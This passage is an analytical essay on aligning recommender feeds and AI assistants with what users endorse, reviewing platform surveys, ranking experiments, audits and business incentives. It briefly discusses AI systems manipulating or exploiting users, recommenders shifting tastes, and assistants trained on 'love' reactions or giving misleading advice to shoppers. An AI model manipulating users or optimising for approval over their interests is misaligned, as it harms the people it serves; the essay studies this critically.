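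A platform can interview people when they join, before its feed has had time to change them, and keep the dated answers for comparison. It can also keep a random group on an unpersonalised feed. If the share of users who are glad to watch arguments rises from 20% to 35% with the personalised feed and from 20% to 25% in the other group, personalisation accounts for about 10 points of the rise. The comparison doesn't show whether the change was good or which individuals it affected. Most new users have spent years on other feeds, which have already influenced their first answers. Asking new users which changes they would welcome may help, though few people can foresee them all.

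Some evidence is harder for the system to influence than a user's ratings. For example, whether a landlord returned the deposit doesn't depend on how the assistant describes the letter it wrote. But outcomes that are easy to record, such as hours of sleep, cover only part of what the user cares about. Paid raters are also safer than users in one respect, because the model usually knows nothing about them and so can't exploit their individual weaknesses, though it can still learn tricks that work on most people. They also don't know what the user values unless they read her stated goals, which the system may have influenced.

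Letting users see and correct the system's model of them helps with mistakes they can recognise. A history of changes would help more than a current profile. It could show, for example, that a user asked for no arguments in March and that arguments now make up a third of their feed. But a user whose tastes have shifted may approve of the change. General warnings seem to offer little protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation, and that people who know AI well are as likely to be deceived as anyone else.

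Outside auditors could look for manipulation that users miss. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that were 79% accurate at recognising exploitative replies, on samples where half the replies were exploitative. If only one real reply in 100 were exploitative, and the detectors were equally accurate on exploitative and harmless replies, about 96% of their alarms would be false. Auditors would also have to measure effects on people. In a study of 10,101 people that Jiang and colleagues summarise, how often a model tried to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on people's decisions about public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

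Developers can limit how hard and how far ahead the system optimises, but no single horizon prevents every kind of harmful influence. A recommender that plans for one evening can't plan ten weeks of recommendations to change someone's tastes. But Carroll and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does. Clickbait attracts clicks today but destroys trust later, which is one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

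Someone who obtained the preference model could use it to manipulate our user, because it may record when she is tired, what she cannot stop watching and what she is ashamed of. Forethought suggests keeping its reflection tool's "psychological map" of the user encrypted on her own device. It also suggests that its warning system keep personal context on the device where possible. A feed could keep the preference model on her phone if the server sent several hundred candidate items for the phone to rank.

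Storing a user's data only on her phone makes mass theft and casual snooping harder, but it does not constrain the software that reads the data, and an update could use the same model to sell her things. The videos she plays would still reveal a good deal about her to the server. Local storage also makes it harder to learn from similar users' data, which the system needs if she gives only eight ratings a year, and harder for an auditor to notice that the system has begun to exploit her. She could share some records with a researcher or an auditor, though the users most at risk may be the least likely to do so.

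## Results from platforms, and who has a reason to use these methods

Several large platforms already rank their feeds partly by users' survey answers. These answers are immediate ratings, but the results still show what changes when a company adds them to a ranking based on behaviour.

### Surveys in ranking up to 2024

In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by a mixture of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first but retention later rose. YouTube has since begun asking some viewers what they thought of a video. It trains a neural network to predict their answers, and ranks videos partly by the answers it predicts for everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 research paper and a 2021 company post as evidence for this system, but give no figure for how using the predictions affected viewers. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE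 Recommender* describes a similar design, which Google researchers tried in live experiments. One network predicts the survey answers that users never gave, and another learns to recommend items for which the predicted answers are favourable.

Figures exist for Facebook because someone leaked its internal documents.

| Change to Facebook's ranking | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added predicted "worth your time" answers for political posts | Leaked document on a 15-day test in 2020 | Views of misinformation fell by 12% |
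| Added predicted dislike, based on light negative feedback such as pressing the X on a post | Leaked analysis from 2022 | "Worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%, "helps to understand political issues" by 3.9%; viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10% |

In both cases, Facebook judged the change by something other than the signal it had added. Adding survey predictions reduced misinformation, which the survey didn't cover, and adding negative feedback improved survey answers. This makes it less likely that the ranking was merely exploiting one measure. Facebook's employees also wrote these documents for colleagues, not for publicity. But outsiders can't check the data, and Cunningham and colleagues give no sample size for either result and no duration for the second. A fall in misinformation also doesn't show that users were happier with what they saw.

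Facebook also lets people ask to see more or less of a kind of post. Meta reports that some users like a post and then ask to see fewer of that kind. A person might like a friend's post out of politeness, for example, and a ranker that used only the like would wrongly treat it as a sign that they want more similar posts.

### Why satisfaction and well-being hardly move

Changes to ranking have had much weaker effects on how people feel about a platform as a whole. In 2018 Facebook began to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5% compared with users who kept the old ranking. A later analysis with large samples found that the effects on satisfaction with the feed were barely significant or not significant. A 2020 document described such satisfaction measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in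 everyday product decisions".

Well-being changed even less. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the 2018 change and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that effects on broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. On a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, 0.05 standard deviations would be a tenth of a point.

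Detecting such small effects takes even more people than testing a single clip. For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of d standard deviations, the same rule of thumb gives roughly

users per group = 16 / d²

| Effect, in standard deviations | Answers needed per group | Users to ask, if one in twenty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 128,000 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 3.2 million |

With 2,000 answers per group, the margin of error is about ±0.06. Even if the estimate were zero, the true effect could be a benefit or harm larger than nearly any that platforms have measured.

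An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a change harmed 5% of users by 0.3 standard deviations and didn't affect anyone else, the average effect would be 0.015, and an experiment would need about 71,000 answers per group to detect it. If the researchers knew in advance who the 5% were, they would need only about 180 answers per group from them. Experiments on individual users also miss what happens when creators adapt to a new ranking, because the people in both groups see posts by the same creators.

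None of this is a reason to assume large hidden effects. If Facebook's 100,000 respondents were evenly split, its survey would probably have detected an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, so the 2018 change can't have done much for the typical user's well-being within six months. Narrower questions are more promising. One platform at the 2024 workshop had found that it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, but that raising general well-being was difficult. Whether someone was glad of Monday's session is also a narrow question, so a better feed could plausibly change her answer without changing her life satisfaction.

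Several platforms at the workshop said that predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers increased retention.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Companies choose which of their tests to describe, so independent audits are valuable. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

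Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection to the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The engagement-based selection also contained angrier tweets and left users feeling worse about the other political side. So engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general, but a poor one for politics. Facebook had reached a similar conclusion by 2021, when it stopped promoting political posts based on their predicted comments and shares.

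The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but mainly because it was more one-sided, with fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards the other.

A preference model might do the same, since someone can sincerely endorse reading only people she agrees with. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference and not just an impulse, in which case asking users days later wouldn't remove it. As a partial remedy, they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. Hostility to the other side then fell sharply, and the feed no longer became more one-sided. Many tweets tie on a three-point scale, so a platform can use ties to consider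 other goals without overriding what users asked for.

The third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidate tweets might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The audit also covered only a single moment, so it can't show how people's feeds or opinions would have changed over time.

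### Platform tests in 2026

Three newer tests give more reliable numbers. Li and colleagues tested Kuaishou's questionnaire method in two sections of the app. Meta tested its survey model for Facebook Reels. Bakhshi and colleagues tested predicted answers to their question about returning for similar posts.

| Predicted answer | Test | What users told the platform | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
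| Satisfied with the video | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic | "Satisfied" up 0.5–0.9%; "dissatisfied" down 0.7–1.1% | Seven-day measure up 0.04% |
| Video matches interests | Over 10 million users | High ratings up 5.4%; low ratings down 6.8% | Up, with no figure given |
| Likely to return for more | 14 days | "Not interested" feedback down 2.6% | Sessions per user up 0.03% |

These results partly fill the gap that Cunningham and colleagues found, since two of the results quantify effects on return visits, but the effects are tiny. If people open an app ten times a week, a rise of 0.03% means three more visits a week for every thousand users. The margin of error on that 0.03% is 0.026 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

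The better survey answers are less surprising, because the companies trained their models to predict those answers. Other measures improved too, which is reassuring. For example, Bakhshi and colleagues found that reported content fell by 1.4%. But Kuaishou's users also watched about 0.5% more, and neither company asked users whether they were glad of the extra time. *Uncertainty as Remedy* reports further gains from correcting errors in the satisfaction data over seven days, but the "user satisfaction metrics" in that test were return visits, viewing and actions such as likes, not answers to questions.

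Seven or fourteen days is also short. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) finds little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts.

### Feeds that users can tune

Instagram now shows people a list of the interests it has inferred and lets them add or remove entries. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Meta system behind this feature. When 393 users reviewed their lists, they rated about 88.5% of the entries as accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched without being interested, the same error our user's log would cause with car-park arguments.

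On average, people received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they asked to add, though some of these videos would have arrived anyway. When the researchers switched off everything that acts on requests, a similar measure fell by 33.5 percentage points but stayed well above zero. Removing interests is harder than adding them, because related videos still get through. An improved filter cut same-day reappearances of removed interests by 11.8%.

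People liked 11.55% of the requested videos, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, and their ratio of positive to negative responses through the feed's controls was more than twice as high. But they also skipped requested videos slightly more often within three seconds, and spent 10% less time on each. Ranking by watch time would therefore have pushed down the videos people had asked for.

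This comparison isn't an experiment, and a video about painting may be shorter than whatever it replaced. Guo and colleagues also don't report whether people with tuned feeds returned more often or were happier with their sessions. People may have asked for what they value and then found it less gripping, or they may have asked for what they wish they were interested in. The result fits both explanations, and ratings a few days later could help to tell them apart.

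### An independent trial over six months

Researchers outside the platform companies can re-rank a feed with a browser extension. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some of these promoted constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, one replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, and one added reliable news.

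Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier ten-day trial on X by Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of 2.1 points. But Gauthier and colleagues found no such change when they switched X users between the platform's algorithmic and chronological feeds, so the kind of re-ranking seems to matter.

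Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. The researchers suggest that people find it unpleasant to read bad news or have their beliefs contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. A feed can therefore benefit society slightly while being slightly worse for its users, the reverse of the Twitter result. One of the five feeds, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced polarisation without making reported experiences significantly worse.

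The effects on use were small and mixed. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. A company may therefore be able to change its ranking without losing traffic. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and none of the five feeds was designed to predict what each user would endorse.

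### Advertising and the time a gain takes

Most large feeds earn money from advertising, so a minute that a user regrets watching can bring in as much as one she is glad of. If our user's feed persuaded her to stop at ten o'clock instead of half past, the company would lose whatever it earned from her in that half hour.

The company may recover such a loss if she stays a customer for longer. Suppose a platform earns 100 a month from each group of new users and loses 5% of them every month. A better feed cuts earnings per remaining user by 2% but reduces the monthly loss of users to 4.8%. Over the group's lifetime, earnings rise from 100/0.05 = 2,000 to 98/0.048, about 2,042. But monthly earnings don't overtake those of the old feed until the eleventh month, and the company takes 26 months to make up the accumulated loss, so a two-week experiment would show only the 2% fall.

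At Facebook and YouTube, quality rules reduced activity at first and raised it later, which suggests that this pattern is real in some cases, but nobody has shown that it holds for endorsement in general. The three platform tests from 2026 don't settle the question, because engagement rose in all of them. Companies tend to launch and publish changes that improve their main figures, so outsiders rarely hear about a feed that users valued more but used less.

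### Griffith's objection

In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, a response to Forethought's sketch, the software engineer Griffith argues that the obstacle is economic rather than technical. About twelve years earlier, he had built a job recommendation system that did little more than show people the jobs that others with similar viewing histories had looked at. He thinks it worked because everyone involved wanted good matches. Employers paid for the listings and wanted suitable applicants who would stay, job seekers wanted suitable jobs, and the site wanted to show employers that it could match the two. The site didn't need users to linger, since those who kept coming back had probably not found a job.

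Griffith expects the opposite on a platform funded by advertising. The company would find that happier, better-informed users spent 30% less time on the app and brought in 30% less revenue. A manager would then "balance" endorsement against engagement until endorsement had little weight.

His evidence from the job site is limited. He reports that the recommendations drew a lot of traffic, but not how many people were hired or what they later thought of the jobs. Even there, the incentives conflicted, because the recommendation page earned nothing directly and drew so many people away from the paid search page that it cost his employer thousands of dollars a day.

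The 30% figure is illustrative, though it is close to Allcott and colleagues' estimate of overuse. Removing all overuse from a feed would be very costly to an advertising business, but revenue might not fall in proportion to use, because advertisers may gain little from someone scrolling absent-mindedly.

Facebook, YouTube and Kuaishou all depend largely on attention, yet all three rank partly by survey answers. Griffith therefore goes too far in saying that a better recommender would not matter at all under the wrong incentives. A weaker claim fits the evidence better, which is that such companies will use what people endorse as long as it also keeps them coming back. That includes demoting clickbait and finding better cooking lessons, but probably not suggesting that someone close the app every weeknight.

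### Forethought's reply: add-ons and new services

Forethought accepts that advertising works against users' interests but doesn't think this rules out endorsement-based feeds, because users should prefer them, at least on reflection. It expects highly customised software and subscriptions to become more practical. If enough people moved to feeds they found healthier, the large platforms would have a reason to follow.

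An add-on that filters an existing platform is the quicker option, since the user keeps her friends and the creators she follows. The six-month trial shows that outsiders can run one on three platforms at once, and Compass already runs on YouTube. But an add-on works only if the platform tolerates it. Forethought expects platforms to resist, and Griffith predicts that they will make legal threats and change their code. An extension can also work only with the items the platform sends it, which in the trial were the top 30 to 50, and it can't easily work inside a phone app.

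A new service avoids these problems but has to find its own content and users. Forethought imagines one that gathers items from many sources and pays for access where necessary. This would suit articles and videos better than posts from friends, who would have to move too. Until they do, people who would prefer the new service may stay where they are.

Preferring a feed on reflection also doesn't guarantee using it. Our user might choose the better feed on Saturday morning and still open the old one on Monday night. But choosing a service is a fairly calm decision, much like setting a time limit in advance. Participants in the 2020 experiment valued their time limits at the equivalent of about $6 a month on average. That suggests real but modest demand, and the people who most wanted to cut down would presumably pay more.

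A company that charges its users can still have interests that conflict with theirs. Griffith gives the example of dating apps, where a perfect match ends two subscriptions, while a series of nearly suitable people can keep both customers paying for years. This is an argument from incentives, and he gives no data on how the apps behave. The argument is strongest where success removes the need for the product. Someone who has cooked a good dinner will want another recipe next week, so a company selling a cooking feed has less reason to disappoint her.

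### Paid AI assistants

A company that sells an assistant for a flat monthly fee has different incentives from one that runs a feed. Suppose a user pays $20 a month and each answer costs the company two cents in computing. If she gets what she needs in 300 answers, the company keeps $14. If the assistant draws her into 600, the company keeps $8. The company would rather she finished quickly, as long as she renews. If it charged by the amount of text or showed advertisements, longer conversations could bring in more money.

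Most people who use an assistant for work or household problems will have another problem tomorrow, so solving today's doesn't end the subscription. That makes the assistant more like the cooking feed than the dating app. Assistants used for companionship and emotional support are closer to the dating app. A company might lose a lonely man as a customer if its assistant helped him make friends, but not if he came to depend on it.

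Someone other than the user may also pay for the assistant. An employer who buys one for its programmers wants working code, which is roughly what the programmers want too, much as at Griffith's job site. But when an airline pays for a chatbot that advises its customers on refunds, the customers' interests conflict directly with the airline's.

A company that sells subscriptions is still rewarded for renewals rather than for good advice. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which describes training on the "love" reactions that people gave Meta's assistant, shows how developers can come to treat the two as the same. The developers favoured this signal partly because users who gave it were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day, even after adjusting for how much they used the assistant that day. Thumbs-up predicted return less strongly, and thumbs-down predicted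 leaving. But people who already like an assistant will both praise it and return, so the correlation doesn't show that more lovable answers make people stay, let alone that the answers served them well.

Forethought's reply seems stronger for assistants than for feeds, because a user can switch assistants without persuading her friends to switch too, though she may lose what the old one had learned about her. Competition then favours the assistant she thinks is better. But the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study could hardly tell a misleading assistant from a more honest one until they learned the outcome. An employer can tell them apart by tracking whether code works or complaints stay resolved. A tenant who needs one letter to one landlord usually can't, so she may keep paying for an assistant that gives her bad advice.
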